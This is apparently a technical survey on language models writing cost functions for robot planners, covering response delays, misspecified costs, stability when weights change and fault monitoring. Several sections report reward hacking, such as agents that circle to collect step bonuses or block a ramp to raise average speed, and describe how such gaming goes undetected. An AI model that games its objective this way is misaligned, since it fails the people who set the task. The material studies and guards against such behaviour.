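Unlike a language model, this search needs a fixed list of terms, a simulator, a numerical score for each attempt, and time. The planner runs only 10 to 16 times a second, so simulated attempts can't go much faster than real ones. If a task took 30 seconds, 200 trials would take 100 minutes, which is too long for a passenger who has asked for a gentler ride.

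A language model needs information on what each term means and roughly how large it gets, while the numerical search needs neither. The search also uses feedback on the weights' effects, whereas GPT-4o-mini chose the weights for the dizzy passenger without feedback from the car's driving.

Engineers can combine the methods by having a language model write the terms and initial weights, then refining the weights numerically. That makes sense for a job that a robot repeats thousands of times, but the score that guides the refinement, like Eureka's fitness function, still has to measure the task correctly.

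### Speed of reaction

The case for an optimizer is strongest when something unexpected happens while the robot is moving, such as a person pushing it. MuJoCo MPC replans within milliseconds, whereas He and colleagues found 15 to 25 seconds between calls to Astra in later records of the elevator task, much longer than it takes to push a humanoid over. Their real robot needed about 39 movement commands per trial without extra information, or one every 19 seconds on average.

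In one simulated trial, Astra wrote a loop without being asked. The loop moved the robot forward a little, took a picture, checked whether the button had lit up and repeated these steps until it had. Four rounds took about 4.6 seconds, and He and colleagues estimate that the loop saved 45 to 75 seconds of waiting for the model.

The average time for the final approach fell from 169 to 118 seconds when the loop became a reusable routine. But the approach took only 120 seconds with a routine that made a single movement and returned a picture. The loop only decided when to stop and couldn't change direction, so a misaligned robot still had to wait for Astra. A planner with a cost on the distance to the button would correct the robot's direction in every cycle.

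Ruan and colleagues' programs run at the robot's normal control rate. The programs' success rate stayed between 58.0 and 62.1 percent when the benchmark changed the objects' positions or the scene's appearance, while that of one trained policy, GR00T N1.7, fell from 39.4 to 13.2 percent when the changes required different movements. The benchmark made these changes before the robot started, so the tests don't show how the programs would respond to a push halfway through a task.

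### Whether these agents write costs

In all three studies, Astra set targets and conditions directly. Its programs for robot hands move to explicit positions and compare measurements with thresholds, and its elevator programs calculate arm positions and check images. In the simulated part of LLM4Robot-Bench, the optimizer cuRobo planned the path to each target, but engineers had built cuRobo's objective and Astra supplied only the goal. This is close to filling in a single target in a reward template.

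A program could also hand the difficult part of a task to a planner. For example, it could find a box, move the gripper next to it and then start MPPI with a cost for tipping the box against a wall. Ruan and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which programs pass the contact phases to learned controllers. *EmbodiedSWE* (2026) studies programs that models develop step by step for long, contact-rich tasks in simulation.

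Some indirect evidence suggests that a planner would help with contact. CoRAL succeeded in 26 of 40 real contact trials with GPT-4o, a much older model, while Astra succeeded in 10 of 33 real attempts at tasks requiring force regulation. But the tasks and robots were different, and CoRAL had motion-capture cameras and could revise its cost function after failures. A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and sensors, once with a planner and once without.

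### The options side by side

| Method | Data and preparation | Reaction while moving | What a person can read beforehand | Physics model and object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for an online planner | No demonstrations; a simulator and suitable state variables | Many times a second | The goal and penalties, but not the motion | Needs both in every cycle |
| Policy trained on a written reward | No demonstrations; many simulated attempts | Fast | The reward, but not the policy | Needs a simulator for training |
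| Direct commands from a language model | None, though recordings help | Often 15 seconds or more | The next movement only | Needs no physics model; judges positions from images |
| Program written in advance | No demonstrations; long development in simulation | Fast, within what the program anticipates | Every step and threshold | Needs a simulator for development and calibrated cameras |
| Policy trained on demonstrations | Many human demonstrations | Fast | Nothing | Needs no physics model |

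A person learns different things from reading each kind of command. A reader can see from a cost function what the robot will try to achieve, but has to guess which motion will minimize it, as with the dizzy passenger's weights. A program lists the movements and the conditions for each, so a reader can follow it line by line. With direct commands, a person could approve each movement, but couldn't review the later ones because the model hasn't chosen them yet.

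Online planning depends most on knowing exactly where things are. CoRAL failed every trial when it had to estimate positions from an image, while Astra completed most of the alignment tasks using ordinary colour images and the arms' own position readings.

Programs depend on the simulator in which the model develops them. Ruan and colleagues measured how the hands' motors respond, which reduced the difference between simulated and real joint angles from 0.8–3.1 degrees to less than 0.2 degrees. They also updated the simulation whenever the real robot behaved differently. After one such update, a program that had played "Ode to Joy" correctly on all 32 test layouts failed on every one, and Astra needed another round of development to get it working on 31. The real hands then played other pieces, but Ruan and colleagues didn't measure success rates over repeated trials on them. An online planner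 would have used the corrected simulation in its next cycle, with the same cost function.

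## Misspecified costs and how optimizers exploit them

A corrected simulation lets a planner predict motion better, but the planner still picks the motion that the cost function scores best, which may not be the one the person wanted. This mismatch between the written cost and the person's intent is called misspecification. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a written reward as misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the order the person would. Their survey covers language models, but the definition suits robots too. Multiplying a whole cost by ten doesn't make it misspecified, because every ranking stays the same.

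An optimizer exploits a misspecified cost when it finds motion that scores well but fails the intended task. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to the common term "reward hacking" because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed function.

### Four sources of unwanted motion

A cost can be missing a term. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a mobile robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives straight through it. The forgotten drawer handle in *Language to Rewards* was a milder case, since the hand merely had no reason to approach the drawer.

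A cost can also have the right terms but the wrong weights. In the simulated collision on the ramp, for example, GPT-4o-mini had raised the weight on speed and lowered the weight on acceleration.

A cost term can also measure the wrong thing. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested a popular risk measure on a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre arena with 12 obstacles, four of them moving. The planner's cost was the distance to the goal plus a penalty wherever several learned dynamics models disagreed about what would happen next, which was meant to keep the robot out of situations it couldn't predict. The robot collided in 26 percent of 200 runs without the penalty, 30 percent with a penalty weight of 1, and 34 percent with a weight of 5. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not the safe ones. A penalty based on the shortest predicted distance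 to an obstacle reduced collisions to 1 percent at the same weight of 5.

Wang recommends testing a proposed term against recorded outcomes before using it. In this test, model disagreement was higher for a state labelled as a collision than for a state without one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predicted distance separated the two kinds of state perfectly, as expected, because a collision means a distance of zero.

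Finally, a planner can fail even with a correct cost if its physics model is wrong. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (Nye, Triest and colleagues, 2026) tested several dynamics models by having MPPI drive a full-sized all-terrain vehicle along a reference path. With a simplified physics model, the vehicle ran wide in turns, and a person had to intervene 3 times on a fast course and 3.75 times per run on a hilly one. With a learned model that used only the vehicle's own motion history, nobody had to intervene on either course. This is not strictly a misspecified cost, because the cost may rank real motions correctly while the planner applies it to wrongly predicted ones.

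A planner can also have a good cost and a good model and still fail to find the best motion. To help distinguish this from a bad cost, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the unwanted motion just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the unwanted motion scores better, the cost encourages it. If the corrected one scores better, the planner failed to find it and probably needs more samples or a better starting plan.

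For an online planner, both scores should cover only the planner's horizon. The robot behind the wall would pass the test over the whole trip, where the detour has the lower cost, but fail it over five steps. More samples would not fix that failure. An engineer should also compare the predicted motion with the measured motion, because a large gap suggests that the dynamics model is wrong.

### Two motions and one weight ratio

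Suppose a robot has to push a block to a target. Motion A keeps the gripper in contact throughout and leaves the block 5 centimetres from the target. Motion B strikes the block, loses contact for ten steps while the block slides, and leaves it 2 centimetres away. The cost is

$$c = w_1 \times \text{final distance in metres} + w_2 \times \text{steps without contact}$$

| | Distance | Steps without contact | Cost with $w_1 = 1000$, $w_2 = 1$ | Cost with $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 1$ |
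|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion A (push) | 0.05 m | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Motion B (strike) | 0.02 m | 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 0.2 + 10 = 10.2 |

The planner strikes the block when the ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ is 1000 to 1 and pushes it when the ratio is 10 to 1. The choice switches where the 3 centimetres that B gains exactly offset ten steps without contact, so $0.03\,w_1 = 10\,w_2$, a ratio of about 333 to 1.

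Neither ratio is wrong in itself. Striking is fine for a hockey puck but bad for a full glass, and a request such as "move it to the mark" doesn't specify which case applies. The cost is misspecified only if it ranks A and B differently than the person would.

The planner's choice depends on the units and the control rate as much as on the weights. If the code measures distance in centimetres, the 10-to-1 weights give A a cost of 50 and B a cost of 30, so the planner strikes the block. If the control rate rises from 10 to 100 steps a second, the same slide lasts 100 steps instead of 10. The 1000-to-1 weights then give B a cost of 120, so the planner pushes the block. A language model can't predict which motion its weights will favour unless it is given the units and the length of a step.

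Some of CoRAL's weights are 1,000 times larger than others, which is an error of this size. Its prompt recommends weights of roughly 0.1 to 10, so the ratio between them can be at most 100 to 1. In this example, any ratio within that limit would lead to pushing, whether or not the person wanted it.

### Why a stronger optimizer can do worse

With the 1000-to-1 weights, a weak planner might still push the block because it never tries the strike. If one random rollout in 200 contains a good strike, a planner with 16 rollouts finds one in about 8 percent of its cycles, and a planner with 512 rollouts finds one in about 92 percent. If the person wanted a gentle push, using more rollouts makes the result worse, even though the planner minimizes the cost better.

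*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) relates the exploitation of misspecified costs to Goodhart's law, by which an objective that closely tracks success can stop doing so when it is strongly optimized. A designer who tests a cost with a slow planner may therefore see only good behaviour.

The best-known experiments on misspecified rewards used trained policies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and blood-sugar control. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural network, and measured the true reward separately.

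In one traffic task, the aim was a short average commute, but the written reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the others a little, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. As a made-up example, if 20 cars all drive at 9 metres per second after the merge, the average is 9. If one car waits and the other 19 drive at 10, the average is 9.5, so the written reward is higher even though one car never arrives.

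The change from merging to stopping was sudden, as it was for three other rewards. Pan and colleagues conclude that tests on weaker agents may give little warning of what a stronger one will do. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. Only one of those five had the right terms with the wrong weights, though the study included four such rewards. The other four of the five left something out, used a different measure or covered only part of the road. Nine hand-picked cases are weak evidence that wrong weights generally do less harm. One of the wrongly weighted rewards also led to worse results with longer training.

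Greater capability didn't always hurt performance on the true objective. In an aeroplane game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting and used the game score as the true objective. Larger networks did better on both, because a plane that survives longer also collects more points.

Careful wording of a reward can't remove the problem. Two rewards form an unhackable pair if no change of policy can raise the score under one and lower it under the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, across all possible policies, the only such pairs are trivial ones, such as rewards that rank every policy identically. That leaves restricting which policies the optimizer may choose, limiting how hard it optimizes, or using a method that doesn't optimize a reward. An online planner with few rollouts and a short horizon already optimizes weakly, but only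 because its computing power is limited, so a faster graphics processor removes that protection.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot shouldn't take the written reward as the definition of its goal. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, so the reward carries information about those situations and little about others. Inverse reward design works backwards from the written reward to the rewards that the designer may have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they tested them:

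$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the written weights and $w^*$ the intended ones. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a motion $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass. The average is over the motions that the written weights would produce in the designer's test environment. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Software inverts this formula to get a probability for each possible $w^*$.

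The designer's test environment contained no lava, so any lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour there, and the written reward gives no evidence of which penalty she intended. Suppose each step costs 1, the straight path takes 6 steps, 3 of them across lava, and a detour around the lava takes 10. If the robot considers lava penalties of 0, 1 and 10 per step, the straight path costs 6, 9 or 36, while the detour always costs 10. A planner that compares worst cases takes the detour, as does one that compares averages (17 against 10). If the test environment had contained lava and the designer had still left it unpenalized, a penalty of 10 would have been much less likely.

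Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, in simulated grid worlds, a robot that reasoned this way did substantially better than one that took the reward literally. But the method needs a known test environment, and a language model answering a typed request often hasn't tested the cost it writes anywhere. The nearest substitute is the scene described in its prompt. If the prompt lists a cup and a table but no person, the lack of a cost term for a person's hand doesn't mean that hitting a hand is acceptable.

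### An audit of generated rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward. Most of the rewards it audits came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and most of the tasks were small grid-world puzzles. In DoorKey, for example, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The game gives a reward only at the end, so the language model had to add rewards for useful steps along the way.

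Wang, Tang and colleagues labelled 49 generated rewards from their revision logs. They classified 23 as reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step drown out the reward for finishing. Another 17 had interface errors, such as a wrong action number or a nonexistent data field. The other 9 were rare or mixed cases. Because the sample includes only rewards that were revised, the counts show the kinds of failure, not how often generated rewards fail.

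One reward function written by a language model gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high total reward, but it solved the DoorKey task in only about 5 percent of attempts. Fifty steps forward earned 1 point, twice the largest bonus the prompt recommended. The language model made this error even though the prompt had asked for one-time bonuses and no continuous rewards.

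To repair a reward, the software trained an agent on it for 500 attempts and compared the success rate with the average reward. A high reward with little success suggested flooding. If both were low, the bonuses were probably too small. The language model received this diagnosis along with its old code and could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run. The table shows average success rates, usually over ten training runs.

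| Reward used for training | DoorKey (8×8 grid) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Generated once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Generated once, with longer training | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three generated | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised from the scores alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised from the scores and a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
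| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

For DoorKey, the paper's abstract compares success rates of 97.6 percent and 2.3 percent, but the lower figure comes from training without any generated reward. The repair itself raised success from 58.3 percent to 97.6 percent.

The controls show that another attempt alone isn't enough, because when the language model had only the scores to go on, its revised rewards for KeyCorridor did worse on average than its first drafts. Giving it a list of common failures restored most of the benefit, and the data can't separate the list's effect from that of the specific diagnosis. The data also can't show that repair beats the simpler method of writing three rewards and keeping the best. Results for KeyCorridor varied widely, with the median run reaching 100 percent and one run reaching only 19 percent.

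The diagnosis can also cause harm. In a rerun with only three training runs, switching off the check for flooding raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent, which suggests the check had been raising false alarms. On simulated running and hopping, where the software had no measure of success, the check raised an alarm in every round, and the language model responded by deleting useful terms from the reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues replaced the check for those tasks, but the revised rewards still brought no clear gain.

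On DoorKey, nearly all of the variation in success rate came from the reward. The standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points across ten training runs with the same reward and 47.5 points across ten different rewards. The typical generated reward for this task therefore either worked well or hardly worked at all, so using the first draft without a trial run is very risky.

The audit is limited evidence about robots because it covers only trained policies and its clear gains are in grid worlds. Not all of the failures would carry over to an online planner. A constant bonus for every step would have no effect on a planner, just as the step count in CoRAL's cutting-board cost has none. The bonus for stepping forward would still matter, since the planner could increase its reward by driving past the goal. Misread variables are probably as dangerous in a planner as in training.

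### What is known about online planners

A case from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to blame one component. Nye and colleagues ran their own learned model on the all-terrain vehicle, with MPPI sampling 825 rollouts ten times a second. People had written the cost:

$$J = J_{\text{speed}} + J_{\text{lateral}} + K_{\text{track}}\,D - K_{\text{progress}}\,P$$

The first two terms are infinite for any rollout that breaks a limit on speed or sideways acceleration, so they act as hard constraints. $D$ is the average distance from the reference path, and $P$ is how far along that path the vehicle gets. (The published formula adds the progress term, but it is clear from the text that the cost is meant to reward progress.) The weight on tracking was much larger than the weight on progress, to discourage cutting corners.

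On the fast course, the vehicle was following the path closely, but 400 milliseconds later MPPI's best plan cut inside it. The planner kept choosing such plans, and the vehicle followed them accurately. After about two seconds, the vehicle was close to dense vegetation and a person took over.

A planner can lower its cost by cutting a corner, because a wider line through a bend lets a vehicle go faster without breaking the limit on sideways acceleration. Suppose the cost is 10 times the average distance from the path minus the distance travelled along it, both in metres. If the vehicle travels 42 metres by cutting the corner, at an average of 0.5 metres off the path, the cost is $5 - 42 = -37$. If it travels 36 metres by staying on the path, the cost is $-36$, so the planner cuts the corner. It stays on the path once the tracking weight is raised from 10 to more than 12.

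Nye and colleagues think the tracking weight was most likely too low. They also blame sparse sampling, since no sampled plan came close enough to the reference path, which would be a failure of search rather than of the cost. Scoring the reference path under the same cost would have helped separate the two causes, but they don't report doing this. Runs with three other learned models used the same cost on that course and needed no intervention, although each model had only one run.

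The published cost function also has no term for vegetation. A half-metre deviation from the path is penalized the same whether it takes the vehicle over open gravel or into bushes. Raising the tracking weight would keep the vehicle away from the bushes only where the path itself avoids them.

There are far fewer documented cases of online planners exploiting language-model-written costs than of trained policies doing so. The closest case is the ramp collision, but the language model didn't write the cost terms themselves there. It did write them in CoRAL, but Cicek and colleagues don't report how often MPPI found an unwanted motion that scored better than the intended one. The clearer examples, such as the planner that threw a cube out of a robot hand to collect a rotation reward, involve costs written by people.

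This scarcity is weak evidence about how often such exploitation happens. Researchers who train policies routinely compare the reward with a separate measure of success, which exposes the gap between them. Papers on online planners mostly report whether the task succeeded, and a trial could fail because of the cost, the model or the search.

### Checking a cost before the robot moves

Some flaws in a reward or cost function can be found without moving the robot. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for rewards and costs in automated driving, and two of them require only scoring a few imagined trips.

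The simpler check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives half its route and crashes. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher score because the reward for progress before it exceeded the penalty for crashing.

The indifference-point check asks how much risk a reward accepts. It adds a third trip, one that succeeds, and looks for the probability of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between staying parked and taking the gamble:

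$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

A reward might give 10 points per kilometre and subtract 100 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre route, a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway scores $50 - 100 = -50$. This reward passes the simpler check. But if $p$ is the probability of a successful trip, solving $0 = 100p - 50(1-p)$ gives $p = 1/3$, so driving scores as well on average as staying parked even when two trips in three end in a crash. Two crashed trips and one successful trip cover 20 kilometres, which is one collision every 10 kilometres.

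With a reward of this form, the length of the route cancels out, and the distance per collision is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, here $100/10 = 10$ kilometres. A designer who would accept one collision in 100,000 kilometres needs a penalty of a million points. A planner that looks 50 metres ahead makes the same trade-off. It earns 0.5 points for that stretch, so it avoids any collision that it predicts with certainty but accepts a risk of about 0.5 percent each time to make progress.

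Even the strictest of the nine published driving rewards would permit about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

One objection to a very large collision penalty is that it can teach a learning agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. An online planner doesn't learn from crashes, so it doesn't need such a schedule, but it can still stop completely if its model predicts a small collision risk on every route.

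Software could run this check on a language-model-written cost in moments, once someone has stated an acceptable collision rate and written down the three trips. The check covers only the outcomes in those trips. It could reveal the problem with a cost like the off-road vehicle's, which scores vegetation and gravel alike, only if one of the trips ended in the bushes.

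## Changing the cost while the robot is moving

An engineer can check a cost function before the robot starts, but the robot can't pause for a check every time the language model revises the cost mid-task. The robot keeps moving under the old cost until the new one arrives, and by then the scene that prompted the revision may have changed.

### How old the cost is

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, its planner replans every 100 milliseconds, and a language model needs two seconds to write a new cost. During that time, the car travels 30 metres and the planner replans 20 times under the old cost. The planner still uses freshly measured positions each cycle, so it reacts to a van that pulls out, but it weighs avoiding the van against speed and comfort using the old weights. The new weights don't account for the van either, because the model received its description of the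 scene before the van appeared.

Measured response times differ by a factor of about 100. The fastest in the table is from *APPLV* (2026), which adds a small network to extract a navigation planner's settings directly from a vision-language model, so the model doesn't have to write them as text. The Jetson Orin is the onboard computer of the small racing car in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*.

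| Model | Where it ran | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters (APPLV) | Consumer graphics cards | 0.27–0.47 s |
| 7 billion parameters, compressed | Desktop graphics card (RTX 3090) | 0.9 s |
| 7 billion parameters, compressed | Jetson Orin | 5.5 s |
| 7 billion parameters, uncompressed | Jetson Orin | 30.5 s |
| 9 billion parameters, in the Lexus trial | The car's own computer | 1.6 s |
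| GPT-3.5, in LanguageMPC | Remote | 2.5 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the elevator task | Remote | 15–25 s between calls |

The delay also depends on the length of the answer. The compressed model on the Jetson wrote 22 tokens per second, so its 121-token answer took 5.5 seconds. At that speed, a 500-token cost program would take 23 seconds. Remote computers can run larger models, but *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that communicating with them adds a delay.

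The racing car's software also has to collect two seconds of driving data before it asks the model whether the car is doing what the person wanted. If the car isn't, a second call turns the model's answer into new MPC settings. If each call takes 5.5 seconds, the new settings arrive 13 seconds after the first measurement they are based on.

Du and Chan point out that control engineers already know these problems from controllers that work over a network. A slow answer is like a delayed signal, and a failed call is like a lost message, after which the controller keeps the last settings it received. This can cause problems when weights meant for three seconds of merging stay in force on the open road. Software can give each cost an expiry time and check that the situation described in the request still holds before applying a late answer.

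### Why a change of weights can undo stability

Proofs that an MPC controller is stable, meaning that the robot settles at its target, usually use the optimal planned cost as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and falls at every step on the way there. *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses this argument. The cost falls because, after each step, the planner can still follow the rest of the old plan with one suitable action added at the end. That plan no longer includes the cost of the first step, and the planner chooses one at least as good. The argument assumes that the planner scores the old and new plans with the same cost function.

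Suppose $a$ and $b$ are a car's squared errors in lane position and in speed. The language model alternates between lane weights, with cost $10a + b$, and speed weights, with cost $a + 10b$. Steering back hard loses speed, and regaining speed makes the car drift out of position in its lane. Suppose one cycle under the lane weights therefore changes the errors from $a$ and $b$ to $a/4$ and $b/2 + 2a$. Under the speed weights, the two errors swap roles. If the weights never change, the cost at least halves in every cycle and both errors shrink toward zero. The table shows what happens if the weights change after every cycle, starting from $a = b = 4$.

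| Cycle | Weights | Cost before | Cost after | $a$ after | $b$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane | 44 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | Speed | 101 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Lane | 207.5 | 93.5 | 5.1 | 42.3 |
| 4 | Speed | 427.6 | 192.7 | 87.1 | 10.6 |

The planner more than halves the cost every time, yet the car ends up much further from its targets than it started. After cycle 1, the cost jumps from 20 to 101 although the car hasn't moved. Each jump is larger than the reduction that follows it.

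### Minimum intervals between changes

The simplest remedy is a dwell time, a minimum interval between changes. In the example, no state costs more than ten times as much under one set of weights as under the other. If $\rho$ is this largest jump, $\lambda$ the factor by which the cost shrinks in each cycle, and $\tau$ the number of cycles between changes, the cost falls from one change to the next when

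$$\rho\,\lambda^{\tau} < 1$$

With $\rho = 10$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, three cycles are too few ($10/8 = 1.25$) and four are enough ($10/16 = 0.625$). If the car spends four cycles under the lane weights and four under the speed weights, its cost under the lane weights drops from 44 to about 10.

*Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for systems whose dynamics switch. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching with Minimum Cost* (2023) is closer to the present case, because each of its modes has its own cost weights and Lyapunov function.

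Four cycles take 0.4 seconds here, so a language model that takes two seconds to respond can't break the rule. But many robots settle more slowly. If the cost shrinks by only 10 percent per cycle, the car needs 22 cycles between changes, or 2.2 seconds. If a change can also raise the cost a thousandfold, the car needs 66 cycles, or 6.6 seconds. An explicit dwell time therefore becomes more necessary as language models get faster.

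A strict minimum time between changes is awkward for a passenger who corrects a request right away. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses an average instead, which allows at most $N_0 + t/\tau_a$ changes in any period of length $t$. With $N_0 = 2$ and $\tau_a = 5$ seconds, the passenger can make two changes in quick succession but no more than 14 in a minute.

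### Blending and refusing changes

Software can also change the weights gradually. If it does so in ten equal steps, one per cycle, the first step raises the weight on $b$ from 1 to 1.9, so the cost can grow at most 1.9-fold. Later steps raise the weight by smaller factors. If the planner halves the cost in every cycle, including those with intermediate weights, the cost keeps falling throughout the change.

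Blending delays an urgent change, by one second in this case. It also works better for weights than for targets. Suppose the old cost penalizes the squared distance to a point on the left of a post, and the new cost penalizes the squared distance to a point on the right. Their blend is lowest between the two points, where the post is.

*Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes a third option. At each step, the controller solves a small optimization problem to find the weights closest to the desired ones under which the planned cost still decreases. For the car after cycle 1, a rule that keeps the cost below its previous value of 44 would let the planner move the weights about 30 percent of the way from the lane weights to the speed weights.

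A stricter rule requires every term of the cost to fall separately. The weights can then change at any time, because a sum of falling terms falls whatever their weights. *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (2025) uses a descent condition of this kind. However, the planner can't let one term rise temporarily to lower another. In each of the paper's test cases, some fixed set of weights reached the target sooner. Only two sets were faster in every case, which suggests that good fixed weights are hard to choose without knowing the case in advance.

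Some car controllers choose among weight sets that engineers prepared beforehand, so they don't have to wait for an answer. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) describes a full-size racing car with separate sets for normal driving, overtaking and being off the track. The off-track set puts much less weight on staying inside the track limits. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024), a trained network picks a set at fixed intervals from a catalogue in which every set is safe when used alone. The lane and speed weights in the example are also safe when used alone, so both the length of the interval and the quality of the sets matter.

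The MPPI planner in *LEMCA* (2026) keeps its warm start when a mode change alters the cost. This avoids a sudden jerk, but the random samples stay close to a plan made for the old cost. If passing an obstacle on the other side is better under the new cost, the planner may take many cycles to find that route or never find it.

### What is proven about language models

None of these results covers the usual case in this field, a sampling planner on a robot that makes and breaks contact. Such a planner has no stability proof even with a fixed cost, so a dwell time is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee stability. Du and Chan find that stability across mode changes triggered by language models is "largely unanalyzed". They know of no benchmark that measures whether a control loop stays stable when the language model makes errors.

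Du and Chan also concede that their stability template needs a limit on the model's errors, which nobody can yet supply in general. A language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its stated confidence doesn't reveal its error rate. The template also assumes that a small error in the settings causes only a small change in the motor commands. That assumption fails where two motions have nearly equal costs. In the earlier example of the arm and the vase, an error that lowers the collision weight from 1.25 to 1.15 sends the arm through the vase.

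### Signs of a wrong cost

A planner produces several numbers in each cycle that could reveal a problem. The first is the planned cost, which should fall as the robot approaches its target. For the robot stuck behind a wall, it stays at 5.0. *Stability of Constrained Adaptive Model Predictive Control Algorithms* (2011) describes a controller that changes its horizon to try to make the cost decrease at each step.

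A planned cost that stays level doesn't always indicate a fault, since a car following steady traffic may have a constant cost for minutes. The monitor also has to compare costs computed with the same weights, or it will raise an alarm whenever the weights change.

The second number is the gap between predicted and measured motion. A large gap can mean that the physics model is wrong, which rewriting the cost won't fix. The third is the time spent on the current subgoal. A robot that should reach a point in 5 steps and hasn't done so after 20 probably needs a new plan or a new cost.

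| Fault | Planned cost | Predicted and measured motion | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon too short | Stays level | Agree | Not reached |
| Wrong physics model | Often higher than predicted | Disagree | Often not reached |
| Condition for ending a stage too loose | May jump at the switch and stay high | Agree | Counted as reached |
| Missing term | Falls | Agree | Reached |
| Cost written for an earlier situation | Often falls | Agree | Often reached |

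The last two rows describe the dangerous cases, because the robot does exactly what the cost function specifies. When the off-road vehicle cut towards the bushes, it followed its plans accurately and the plans scored well, so a monitor using only the planner's own numbers could not have detected the problem. A weight that favours speed too much over safety can likewise go unnoticed until a collision.

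Detecting these faults requires information from outside the cost function. The racing car's software compares the driving data with the person's instruction. For "Drive normally!", it gave the language model four samples of position, speed and distance to the walls, plus a flag for crashes. The model detected that the car was weaving, driving at 1 metre per second instead of the normal 5 to 7, and passing 10 centimetres from the wall.

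The researchers tested this judgment on 200 recorded states paired with eight instructions. GPT-4o was right in 81.7 percent of cases, and in 92.5 percent when the prompt also listed normal speeds and safe distances. The compressed model on the car was right in 87.0 percent after special training and with the same kind of hints. If it checked the car every 5.5 seconds and were wrong equally often on the road, it would be wrong about once every 42 seconds, and some of those errors would replace a good cost with a worse one.

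The researchers picked eight instructions that ordinary code could check had been carried out, so a few lines of code would have been faster and more reliable than the language model. The language model is more useful for requests that nobody foresaw. Even then, four samples in two seconds are too few to show a fast shake, and the researchers acknowledge that the loop may miss such details.

On the real car, the loop detected a crash, had the car reverse and then let it drive on. An 11-second wait for two answers is acceptable when the car is stopped against a wall, but too long when it is approaching one.

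### What to do until the answer comes

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built the wait into the planner. Their system, tested on small drones and in simulated driving, works in two stages:

1. A small language model turns each observation into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The software compares this vector with those from earlier trouble-free operation. If even the most similar one is too different, it raises an alarm.
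2. A larger model then reasons about whether the unusual thing is dangerous and which recovery plan to use. From the moment of the alarm, the planner chooses only motions that keep all the recovery plans possible for the longest time the answer can take.

The first stage runs 20 times a second on a Jetson Orin, which Sinha and colleagues report is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet. At 50 milliseconds per check, a GPT-4 answer would take about 18 seconds. The alarm threshold is a percentile of the scores from normal operation. At the 95th percentile, one normal observation in 20 would set off an alarm, or about one per second, so the threshold has to be much stricter or the robot has to tolerate frequent false alarms.

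The alarm doesn't depend on the cost, so it can go off for something the cost leaves out, such as burning debris on a drone's landing site. But it can't detect a bad cost in a familiar scene.

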